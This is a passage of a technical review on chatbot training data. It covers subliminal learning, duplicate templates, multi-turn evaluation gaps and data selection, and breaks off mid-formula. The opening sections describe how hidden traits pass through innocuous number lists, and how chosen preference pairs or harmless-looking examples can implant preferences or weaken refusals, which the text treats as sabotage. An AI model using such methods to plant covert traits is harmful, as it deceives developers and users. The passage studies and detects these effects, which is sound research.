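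Developers may be able to detect risky examples before training. Lambert describes a method that finds a direction in a model's internal activity for a trait such as malice, then measures how far each training example departs from the model's usual activity along that direction. The method can flag examples that ordinary content filters miss. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such directions with gradients. He and colleagues also used gradients, comparing them to find harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals.

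### Subliminal learning

A dataset can also carry a trait that no reader could find in it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then tune a second copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. This student is never given the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than it did before tuning.

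*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one explanation of subliminal learning. Instructing the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its activations, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student trained to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats. This requires the student's activations to be organised like the teacher's, so the effect normally requires both to have the same base model.

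Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. With a LoRA adjustment of rank 32 (the rank limits how complex the adjustment can be), a student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before tuning. At rank 2, the rate was 1.0%. Removing the system prompt used in training lowered the rank-32 student's rate to 12.9%. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1 or under full tuning. Their paper's title slightly overstates the evidence, because the original study also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its tuning service works.

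Chat logs are poorly suited to subliminal learning. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains replies from 25 models, and a developer who trains on them usually lacks the shared base model that the effect depends on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that number lists gave the strongest effect in the original study, so ordinary conversation may have a weaker effect. The risk is more realistic when a company trains a new version of a model on an old version's replies.

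Existing human-made data can also carry a hidden preference if someone selects it for that purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores pairs of replies by how closely people's choices match those of a model instructed to have a certain trait. A developer then trains on the highest-scoring pairs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the method to several datasets, including OpenAssistant, using a model instructed to love owls. This is preference training on deliberately chosen pairs, so it is better evidence about sabotage than about accidents in instruction tuning.

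### Copies of one template and repeated passes

Developers often go over a good dataset several times, and this might seem no different from training on a log full of duplicates. The difference lies in the proportions. Suppose that a dataset has $n_i$ copies of conversation $i$, that all conversations are equally long, and that training makes $k$ passes. The share of training that goes to conversation $i$ is

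$$\frac{k\,n_i}{\sum_j k\,n_j} = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Duplicate conversations teach a model one thing at the expense of the rest. Extra passes over the dataset teach everything more thoroughly without changing each conversation's share of the training. In a dataset of 900 different conversations and 100 copies of one request for a product description, the copied conversation gets 10% of the training however many passes there are. After 32 passes, the model has seen it 3,200 times and each of the others 32 times.

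Kopiczko and colleagues found a surprisingly large benefit from extra passes over the same examples. They kept the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. Each example was a single request with long reasoning before the answer. The scores are averages over the same mathematics and science tests as before.

| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
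|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The researchers used the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition. Gains levelled off once a model could predict almost every token of its training answers, and the smallest model then got worse.

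Much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass over the large set, Olmo 3 finished 24% of its attempts and ran into the length limit on the rest. After 32 passes, it finished about 89%. An unfinished attempt gives no answer, so it scores badly however good the reasoning is. Repetition may help less with ordinary chat replies, which are much shorter and make it easier to learn when to stop. Bekbayev and colleagues had seen quality fall after more than one pass over their chatbot-app data.

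The experiment weakens one common reason for keeping duplicates, which is that removing them makes the dataset smaller. A developer who cuts WildChat-4.8M to a fraction of its size can make several training passes over what is left. The experiment did not vary the number of copies of a single template, so it does not support leaving duplicates in.

The damage from a template also depends on which parts of the requests and replies vary. Exact copies push the model towards reciting one answer. The requests for Midjourney prompts in WildChat-4.8M have different subjects and different replies, so a model trained on them would learn to write such prompts, but far more thoroughly than most users need. If the replies to a very common template all open with the same words, that opening may also spread to other requests, as stock disclaimers can.

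## What multi-turn tests revealed, from MT-Bench in 2023 to TurnWise in 2026

Most of the experiments with wrong answers, toxic replies and repeated examples tested models on single requests. Such tests cannot detect when a chatbot answers the first question well and the fourth one badly. The multi-turn gap is how much worse a model does late in a conversation than on an equivalent single request. It is hard to measure because a later question usually differs from the first one and depends on what the model has already written.

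### The second question in MT-Bench

The group behind Vicuna published MT-Bench in 2023. It has 80 opening questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, role-play, mathematics, programming and the humanities. For example, a model might have to write a short notice about a road closure and then rewrite it as a poem. The model's first answer is in its context when it writes the second. ACUTE-Eval had people compare complete conversations, but MT-Bench uses GPT-4 as a judge to score each answer separately out of ten, so researchers can compare a model's first and second turns.

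Zhao and colleagues used MT-Bench to test WildLlama, which they made by tuning the pretrained Llama-2 7B on raw WildChat conversations from April to July 2023.

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 6.68 | 5.57 | -1.11 |
| WildLlama 7B | 6.80 | 5.90 | -0.90 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 6.41 | 6.12 | -0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.06 | 7.81 | -0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 | +0.07 |

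Vicuna and WildLlama beat Llama-2 Chat on the opening questions but lost to it on the follow-ups. Both learned to chat only by imitating recorded conversations, which suggests that the recordings were better training for starting a conversation than for continuing one. About 59% of WildChat's conversations have a single turn, and users often change the subject in the others. One user asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then asked for code for a home page. Such a conversation counts as multi-turn but doesn't train a model to use earlier turns.

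A shortage of later turns probably does not fully explain the drop in scores. ShareGPT's conversations have more turns on average than WildChat's, yet the score of Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT, fell further. How developers prepared the conversations may also matter. Zhao and colleagues split long conversations as Vicuna's developers had, so both models probably learned from segments that refer to missing text.

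These scores cannot prove that the data caused the drops. The follow-ups may simply be harder, and harder questions may lower a small model's scores more than those of GPT-4, which was also grading its own answers. A weak first answer also makes it harder to give a good second one. Llama-2 Chat, unlike the other two, was also trained on human preferences, so its smaller drop may come from that training rather than from cleaner conversations.

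MT-Bench also has only 80 questions. If the change in score between turns has a standard deviation of three points across questions, the average change has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.34. The difference between Vicuna's drop and WildLlama's could then easily be due to chance. The much larger difference between Vicuna's drop and Llama-2 Chat's is more likely to be real. A better test would compare each follow-up with the same request asked on its own, but a follow-up such as "now make it a poem" makes no sense without the first turn.

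### Measuring repetition across turns

One way for a late reply to be bad is to repeat an earlier one. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measure this in two ways. For sentence reuse, a small language model turns each sentence into a vector. They count a sentence as reused if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of any sentence from an earlier turn is above 0.8. For four-word repetition, they take the distinct four-word sequences in a reply and calculate what share of them has appeared before. If $G_t$ is the set of these sequences in turn $t$, the share is

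$$\frac{|G_t \cap (G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_{t-1})|}{|G_t|}$$

Suppose an assistant first writes "Boil the vinegar for ten minutes. Then rinse the kettle with cold water." Later it writes "Lemon juice works as well. Rinse the kettle with cold water afterwards." The later reply has six four-word sequences within its sentences, three of which appeared in the earlier one: "rinse the kettle with", "the kettle with cold" and "kettle with cold water". Four-word repetition is 50%. Sentence reuse is also 50%, because one of the two sentences closely matches an earlier one. If the last sentence had been "Afterwards, flush it out using fresh tap water", four-word repetition would be zero. Sentence reuse would still be 50% if the two sentences' vectors were similar enough, so this measure can detect repetition that a search for identical words misses.

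Both measures rise as a conversation grows, even if the speaker's habits stay the same, because each new reply has more earlier text to match. Suppose every reply has ten sentences and any two sentences have a 0.5% chance of counting as similar. A sentence in the second reply has ten earlier sentences to match, so the probability of at least one match is $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or 4.9%. A sentence in the tenth reply has 90, which raises the probability to 36%.

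Some repetition is also necessary. A conversation about one subject has to reuse names and terms, and a user who asks for a small change to a letter expects most of the letter back. A dataset of long conversations will therefore look more repetitive than a dataset of short ones, even if its replies are equally good. A fair comparison uses replies from the same turn number that answer similar kinds of request.

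Herbster and colleagues handle the first problem by also reporting results for an unmodified model. They altered the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to make it more honest or compassionate, and had a second copy play the user for five or ten turns. Repetition rose over the conversation even in the unmodified model. It rose most when they added the same vector to the model's activity at every token, and much less when they adjusted the activity at only some tokens. The model's parameters never changed, so training data did not cause these differences. See and colleagues found much the same with decoding methods in 2019.

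### Requests split over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested models on the same tasks given in one message and spread over several. It split each of 600 requests from existing tests into short pieces. In one school mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

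A model given only the rate and the target may answer three hours. Once it is told about the melting, it has to change its answer to five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so the model could make several attempts. In a control condition, the model received all the pieces at once as a list. The table gives the average scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest of the 15 models.

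| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, the score fell by an average of 39% relative to the original request. Putting the pieces in one message lowered it by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The drop was no smaller for stronger models. GPT-4.1 kept 62% of its single-message performance, and the small Llama 3.1 8B kept 63%. Two models that reason at length before answering lost about as much as the others.

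Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times, which let them divide the loss into two parts. A model's aptitude $A$ on a request is the 90th percentile of its scores, roughly its performance on a good day. Its unreliability $U$ is the distance from the 10th percentile to the 90th:

$$A = P_{90}, \qquad U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Suppose a model averages 60% over ten tasks. If it always solves six tasks and always fails the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each of nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

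Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The definitions of these measures favour the conclusion that the problem is one of consistency. On four of the six tasks, every run scores either 0 or 100, so a model that solves a problem in only two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 under the usual way of calculating percentiles, although its average is 20. The small loss of aptitude therefore means that models could still solve most of the problems occasionally.

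Lowering the temperature helped little when requests were split across turns. For GPT-4o-mini, a temperature of zero cut unreliability from 16.0 to 6.8 on complete requests, but left it near 50 on split ones while the simulated user still varied its wording. A single different word early in a conversation can change how the rest of it develops.

Splitting a request at all mattered more than the number of pieces. In a smaller experiment with 31 requests and two models, performance was already much less reliable when the request came in two parts. But performance didn't drop in a translation test, where each message added two German sentences and the model translated everything so far. New sentences in that test leave the earlier translation intact, whereas the fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

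A model that simulates the user is more orderly than a person. It never abandons the conversation or changes its request, and by the end it has supplied everything the task needs. Laban and Hayashi therefore expect real conversations to go worse. However, real users often state their whole request at once, and they can point out a wrong guess when they see one.

### Unclear intent, old answers or formatting tokens

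Laban and Hayashi think that models answer too early and then build on their own guesses. In programming and mathematics, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This difference may be exaggerated, because a correct answer ended the conversation and a first attempt that succeeded may therefore have counted as a late one. The length of the programs is better evidence. Correct programs written over several turns were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single request, as if parts of earlier drafts had stayed in.

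Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, attribute most wrong final answers to this tendency to hold on to earlier answers. They had GPT-4o classify the cause of each wrong final answer, and it traced 70% to 90% of them to the model's previous replies. That share depends on the choice of conversations, because they kept only problems that the model could usually solve from a single message, which excludes many of the mistakes a model would make anyway. GPT-4o also rated how closely each final reply followed the reasoning of the one before. The ratings were about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong, so the models apparently kept to bad reasoning as much as to good.

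They then tried to remove the habit by training on mathematics conversations in which the model had gone wrong. For instruction tuning, they appended a correct answer to each flawed conversation. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct final answers and replies to which the original model would assign a high probability if given the complete request in one message. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved when the user added facts one by one, and when the user started with wrong facts and corrected them.

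| Model | Facts added: before | Instruction tuning | Reinforcement learning | Facts corrected: before | Instruction tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 53.3 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 74.0 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 82.6 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 51.9 | 64.0 |

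Instruction tuning on good final answers helped all four models use additional facts, but made three of them worse at accepting corrections. Reinforcement learning improved both abilities. It also raised scores on programming requests split across turns, though the training conversations contained only mathematics. Tuning on good final answers is therefore only a partial remedy, at least in models this small.

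Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree that the model is mainly at fault. In their view, a vague message fits several possible intentions, and the model picks the one that an average user would have. They write the probability of a response $R$ in a conversation $C$ as a sum over the user's possible intentions $I$:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

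$P(R \mid I)$ describes how the model carries out a clear request, and $P(I \mid C)$ how it guesses what the request is. If the loss comes from the guessing, a model that is better at programming or mathematics will lose just as much. GPT-5.2's average score on four tasks did fall steeply, from 91 to 48.5, when the requests were split across turns.

One proposed remedy is to put a second model between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and writes one complete request, following rules that another model derived from a few failed conversations. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5 to 72.6 and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6 to 73.9. Giving GPT-4o-mini a memory tool that retrieves facts from earlier messages raised its average only to 56.5, so forgetting does not seem to be the main problem.

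The improvement fits the explanation by Chen and colleagues equally well, because the assistant receives a clean request without its own failed answers, and under one of the derived rules the intermediary ignores what the assistant wrote. Unclear intent also cannot fully explain the results of this test, because the user has supplied every fact by the last message, and models solved most of the tasks when they received the same facts as a list.

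Laban and Hayashi ran a condition that helps separate the two explanations. After a split conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one final message. This made the request as clear as in the list version, but the old answers were still in the context.

| Average on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
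| The same, then all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the request recovered about half of the loss, 16 of 34 points for GPT-4o-mini and 17.5 of 32 for GPT-4o. The repeated request was clear, so the remaining loss must come from the earlier conversation. Scattered information and old answers seem to matter about equally for these two models, though the old answers may matter more, because the final message also gave the model an extra attempt.

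A third proposal, made by Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *MARS-Bench*, is that the special tokens separating the messages may draw the model's attention away from the content. They gave models written commentary on basketball and ice hockey games, either as one long text or as a 20-turn dialogue, and asked about the game. They report that most models did worse with the dialogue. OpenAI's o1 fell from 81% to 63%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 92% and Grok 3 rose slightly, from 63% to 66%.

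To look for a mechanism, they plotted attention inside Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Attention to the important passage was 2.6 times weaker with 20 turns than with one, and the end-of-message tokens received a noticeable share. They did not test whether removing these tokens improved the answers, and a pattern in one small model may not hold for o1.

Formatting tokens are a poor explanation for the larger losses. Splitting a request into two parts adds only a few of these tokens but makes GPT-4o unreliable, and the translation dialogues contained them without any drop in performance. Yang and colleagues also found that most models kept track of the score better when they updated it in 10 or 20 small steps than when they had to work it out at once. Many turns can even help if each contains a task the model can finish.

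None of these experiments compared models trained with and without flawed conversations, so any link to the data is indirect. Laban and Hayashi cite a study of chat logs in which people were 15 times as likely as language models to ask a follow-up question. In such logs, the assistant answers nearly every vague request immediately and rarely asks a question back, so a model trained on its replies could plausibly learn to guess. But the commercial models in these tests had gone through several further stages of training on private data, any of which could have taught the same habit.

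### TurnWise's single-turn comparison

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a test that measures the multi-turn gap more directly than MT-Bench does. The test takes requests from AlpacaEval, a widely used single-turn test, and adds related questions before them to make conversations of up to eight turns. In one example, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports history, then asks the model to describe, as a commentator, the winning play in the last seconds of a championship game. The final request makes sense on its own, so researchers can also give it to the model without the earlier turns.

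GPT-4 wrote all the earlier assistant replies, so every model answers the same final request after the same conversation. This removes two of the difficulties in the split-request experiments, missing information and the model's reliance on its own earlier mistakes.

An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, compares the model's answer at the end of the conversation with two other answers. The absolute score is the percentage of wins, corrected for length, against GPT-4's answer to the request alone. The AlpacaEval score comes from the same comparison without a conversation, so the difference between the absolute and AlpacaEval scores is a multi-turn gap. For the self score, the judge compares the model's answer at the end of the conversation with the same model's answer to the request alone. A self score below 50% means that the judge usually preferred the answer without the conversation.

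| Model | AlpacaEval | Absolute score | Difference | Self score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | -5.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | -0.9 | 42.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | -7.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | -0.8 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | -5.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | +2.4 | 40.2 |

These gaps are only a few points, far smaller than the losses on split requests. The scales differ, but the contrast suggests that finished models have much less trouble with the length of a conversation itself than with requests that change during it.

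The two scores do not always agree. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better against GPT-4 with a conversation than without one, yet its answers with a conversation lost about 60% of comparisons with its own answers without one. Length may be part of the reason, because LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers and the self score does not correct for this. If a model imitates GPT-4's earlier replies and these are shorter than its own, its answer could lose without being worse. Graf and colleagues consider the self score the better measure for very weak and very strong models, whose absolute scores depend mostly on general ability.

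### Training Olmo on synthetic conversations

Graf and colleagues then tested whether additional conversations would close the gap. They used a version of Ai2's Olmo 3 7B that had finished instruction tuning but not preference training. Its training data was mostly single-turn examples.

TurnWise built each new conversation from a user's request in WildChat. GPT-4.1 wrote one to seven other user messages based on that request. Some were paraphrases that imitated a dissatisfied user asking again, and others were related questions. These went before the original request, and GPT-4.1 or Qwen 3 32B wrote the assistant's replies. GPT-4.1 wrote each user message without seeing the others, which is cheap and keeps the conversation from drifting. Some runs also included self-talk, in which a model plays the user and reacts to each reply. Another version of the mixture kept only the first turn of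 each conversation.

| Training | Absolute score | AlpacaEval | Self score | Instruction-following | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 10.0 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 stacked conversations | 24.1 | 25.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 20.7 | 25.6 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| The same mixture, first turns only | 16.9 | 25.5 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
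| The same mixture, at most two turns | 20.7 | 22.7 | 43.5 | 76.3 | 62.2 |

With 10,000 stacked conversations, the absolute score rose from 10.0 to 24.1, while the AlpacaEval score rose only from 23.9 to 25.1. The gap between them shrank from 13.9 points to 1.0. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the training answers and also judged the results, so it may have favoured its own style. But that bias should also have raised the AlpacaEval score, which barely changed.

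Most of this benefit came from new answers to single requests, not from practice with conversations. The full mixture raised the absolute score by 10.7 points, and the same mixture with only first turns raised it by 6.9. On the self score, the gains were 11.8 and 10.1 points. Two turns and eight turns gave the same absolute score, 20.7.

The additional training also lowered some scores. With the stacked conversations, the score on a test of following exact instructions fell from 81.3 to 76.7, and MMLU fell from 66.7 to 61.4. The model trained on first turns alone lost even more, so the multi-turn format was not the cause. Graf and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is sensitive to the quality of the models that write the answers. But any further training on a narrower set of examples might have had the same effect. They did not test this by continuing training on Olmo's original data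 for the same number of steps.

Preference training avoided most of these losses. Olmo's usual preference data, without any multi-turn examples, raised the absolute score from 10.0 to 37.4 and reduced the gap to 5.4 points. Adding 20,000 synthetic conversations raised the score to 43.4 and reduced the gap to 1.3, with no meaningful change in instruction-following or MMLU. The single-turn result also supports one of the doubts about the WildChat comparison, that preference training may well explain why Llama-2 Chat fell less on MT-Bench than Vicuna and WildLlama.

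The quality of the earlier replies had little effect. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them instead of GPT-4, the scores in the table's first and third rows changed by less than two points. This is compatible with the evidence that models hold on to old answers, because the earlier replies in TurnWise answer other questions. A mediocre reply to a different question does much less harm than a wrong draft of the answer the user now wants.

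### Missing conversations or flawed ones

The runs with the mixture roughly divide Olmo's original 13.9-point gap. New single-turn answers removed 5.3 points, later turns removed another 3.7, and 4.9 remained. By this count, a lack of multi-turn examples accounts for about a quarter of the gap, and the available single-turn examples account for more than a third. Each figure comes from one training run, so the proportions are uncertain. The stacked conversations alone removed nearly the whole gap, but they had no first-turn version for comparison.

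Different training data fixed most of the problem in this one model, so the data was a large part of the cause. This result is weaker evidence about finished chatbots, whose gaps on this test are already small, and it does not address the 39% loss on split requests. The training conversations also have almost the same structure as the test, a series of related questions followed by a request that makes sense on its own. Graf and colleagues did not report whether the tuned models became any better at revising an answer after the user added a fact.

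The experiment suggests that the original data suffered more from missing conversations than from flawed ones. Graf and colleagues added examples and removed none. Their stacked conversations are poor dialogues by ordinary standards. The user never reacts to a reply, and in some conversations asks the same thing several times in different words, which would produce high scores on both measures of repetition. Adding these conversations still helped, and on this test they did slightly better than the mixture with more natural self-talk.

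Flawed conversations may still do harm. A model can need more later turns in its training data and also learn bad habits from the ones it has, such as making up text that was cut from the conversation or answering a vague request without asking what the user meant. To measure the effect of such flaws, researchers would have to keep the number of turns constant and change only the share of flawed conversations. They can come closer to that by comparing a random sample with an equally large one chosen by dialogue-level selection, which scores whole conversations before training.

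## Cleaning and selecting conversations, from hand-written rules to whole-dialogue scoring in 2026

FastChat's cleaning script removes specific faults, such as button labels and empty messages, and keeps everything else. In data selection, a developer instead scores every example and trains only on the best ones, hoping that a small, clean dataset will produce a better model than a large, messy one. Two papers from 2023 made this idea popular.

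### LIMA and AlpaGasus

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 and sampled the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. For Stack Exchange, a program kept only well-rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any that used the first person or mentioned other answers.

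Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other chatbots. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use when answering people.

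They tested quality and quantity separately on a smaller LLaMA. With ChatGPT rating answers on a six-point scale, a model tuned on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored half a point higher than one tuned on 2,000 unfiltered examples. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no improvement. However, the filter also selected for length and style, and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so it's unclear how much of the half point came from better content.

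LIMA's original 1,000 examples contained no multi-turn conversations. When the researchers held ten conversations with the model, 15 of its 42 replies did not do what they asked. After they added 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model, 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share they considered excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test was small and the researchers graded it themselves, but the drop in failures is too large to dismiss. As in the TurnWise experiments, the model improved because its developers added conversations, not because they removed flawed ones.

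*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of examples by having ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5 and keeping the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Three people compared a 13-billion-parameter model tuned on this selection with one tuned on the full dataset. The model tuned on the selection won on 63 of 160 requests, lost on 33 and tied on 64. It also did better than a model tuned on a random sample of the same size, so the benefit did not come simply from using less data.

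On MMLU's exam questions, the full dataset still did best:

| Tuning data | 7-billion-parameter LLaMA | 13-billion-parameter LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,002 examples | 40.86 | 47.89 |
| 9,229 selected examples | 38.78 | 46.12 |
| 9,229 random examples | 36.93 | 44.98 |

Selection recovered 47% of the performance the smaller model lost when the dataset shrank, and 39% for the larger model. Models tuned on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than the one tuned on all 9,229. Chen and colleagues therefore have good evidence for removing bad answers, but much less for keeping a dataset small.

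### More data, lightly filtered

Ai2's developers went back to large datasets for *Tulu 3* (2024), a family of open chatbots tuned on 939,344 examples. When they trained on smaller samples of this mixture, the average score was lower, and school mathematics in particular kept improving up to the full size. (TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, got worse with more data.)

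This doesn't necessarily contradict LIMA. Zhou and colleagues added more examples from a single website and measured general helpfulness, whereas the Tulu 3 mixture includes mathematics, programming and several other skills, each with its own test. A model may learn the style of a good answer from a thousand examples and still need many more to improve at mathematics.

Tulu 3 and Ai2's later Olmo 3 both use WildChat and OpenAssistant, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes more extensive filtering. The Olmo 3 figures below are for the versions that reason before answering.

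| | Tulu 3 | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from WildChat | 100,000 of 241,307 with GPT-4 | 83,054 | 76,209 |
| Requests from OpenAssistant | 7,132 of 88,838 | 6,800 | 6,647 |
| Answers to WildChat requests | GPT-4's originals | New ones from DeepSeek R1 | New ones from DeepSeek R1 |

The Tulu 3 developers generally kept answers written by people or leading models and replaced answers from weaker models with new ones from GPT-4o. They removed empty messages and answers that mentioned a model or its developer. They left out ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to have their conversations released or used for training.

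They also searched the users' messages for test questions. A message counted as a match if it shared eight-token sequences covering more than half of a test question. This removed 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, which overlapped with safety tests, perhaps because both contain jailbreak prompts that people copy from one another. Scores fell slightly after several rounds of this cleaning, so the earlier scores had probably been slightly too high.

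Olmo 3's filters also check for excessive repetition, unfinished reasoning, statements about when a model's knowledge ends, and too many Chinese characters. Another step sorts requests by topic, then removes or reduces those of no use to a text-only model, such as requests for a picture, along with excess greetings. Before training the 32B model, the developers removed further irrelevant requests, as well as answers in which the model claimed another identity. This probably accounts for most of the 8% drop in WildChat requests between the two versions. The developers report that topic filtering improved the model's behaviour, but they judged this informally on their own test set and give no scores.

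The scores they do give show the effect of removing WildChat entirely. Without it, Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 12.4 to 7.5 on AlpacaEval and from 60.1 to 58.9 on average. Five runs that differed only in the random seed averaged between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drop in the average is unlikely to be chance. The safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2.

For Olmo 3's reasoning version, the developers started from 100,000 examples of mathematics, programming and science, and added one kind of data at a time:

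| Training data | AlpacaEval | Exact instructions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 19.0 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| + WildChat and OpenAssistant | 38.5 | 48.8 | 28.7 |
| + Synthetic exact instructions | 34.2 | 70.4 | 25.0 |
| + Safety data | 33.0 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| + Aya, a multilingual dataset | 30.2 | 39.6 | 30.5 |

Real conversations from WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score most, but even safety data raised it by 14 points, so much of the gain came from adding almost anything other than technical problems. A similar experiment on the version of the model that answers directly gives stronger evidence for WildChat, which raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2, while none of seven other additions raised it above 6.8.

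These experiments show that a filtered service log is useful for training. They provide little evidence about whether the filtering helped, because neither team compared filtered WildChat with an unfiltered sample of the same size.

### How MDS scores a conversation

These rules mostly examine single messages or answers, so they can miss a conversation that gradually drifts off topic. Li and colleagues, who had found such drift in banking conversations, published MDS (Multi-turn Dialogue Selection), a method for selecting whole dialogues, in April 2026. It first finds a varied set of conversations, then picks the best-structured ones.

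In the first stage, a small language model turns each user message into a vector. If $q_t$ is the vector for turn $t$ of a conversation $d$ with $T$ turns, the conversation's position is the average

$$v_d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

Li and colleagues leave the assistant's replies out of the average because stock phrases in them could make unrelated conversations look alike. They call this average a trajectory, although it doesn't depend on the order of the turns. If a user asks about visas and then about soup, the average falls somewhere between the two subjects.

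A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the conversations into 1,000 bins. Within each bin, the program repeatedly adds the conversation with the highest value of

$$0.5\,s_i - 0.5\,r_i$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity of conversation $i$ to the centre of the bin, and $r_i$ is its similarity to the closest conversation already chosen. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.90 to the centre but 0.85 to an earlier choice. It scores 0.025. Another, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.40, scores 0.15 and goes in first. This keeps near-duplicates out until the more distinctive conversations have had their chance. The first stage ends when the program has kept half of each bin.

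In the second stage, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lists the entities mentioned in each question and answer, such as people, products or substances, and rates from 0 to 2 how well the form of the answer suits the question. For example, a request for a short list should get a short list. MDS rejects any conversation with an average form rating below 1.

It ranks the remaining conversations by their entities. Let $E_t^A$ be the set of entities in the answer at turn $t$, $E_{\le t}^Q$ those the user has mentioned so far, and $E_{<t}^A$ those in the assistant's earlier answers. The score for the turn is

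$$\text{ent}_t = \frac{|E_t^A \cap E_{\le t}^Q|}{|E_t^A|} + \frac{|E_t^A \setminus E_{<t}^A|}{|E_t^A|}$$

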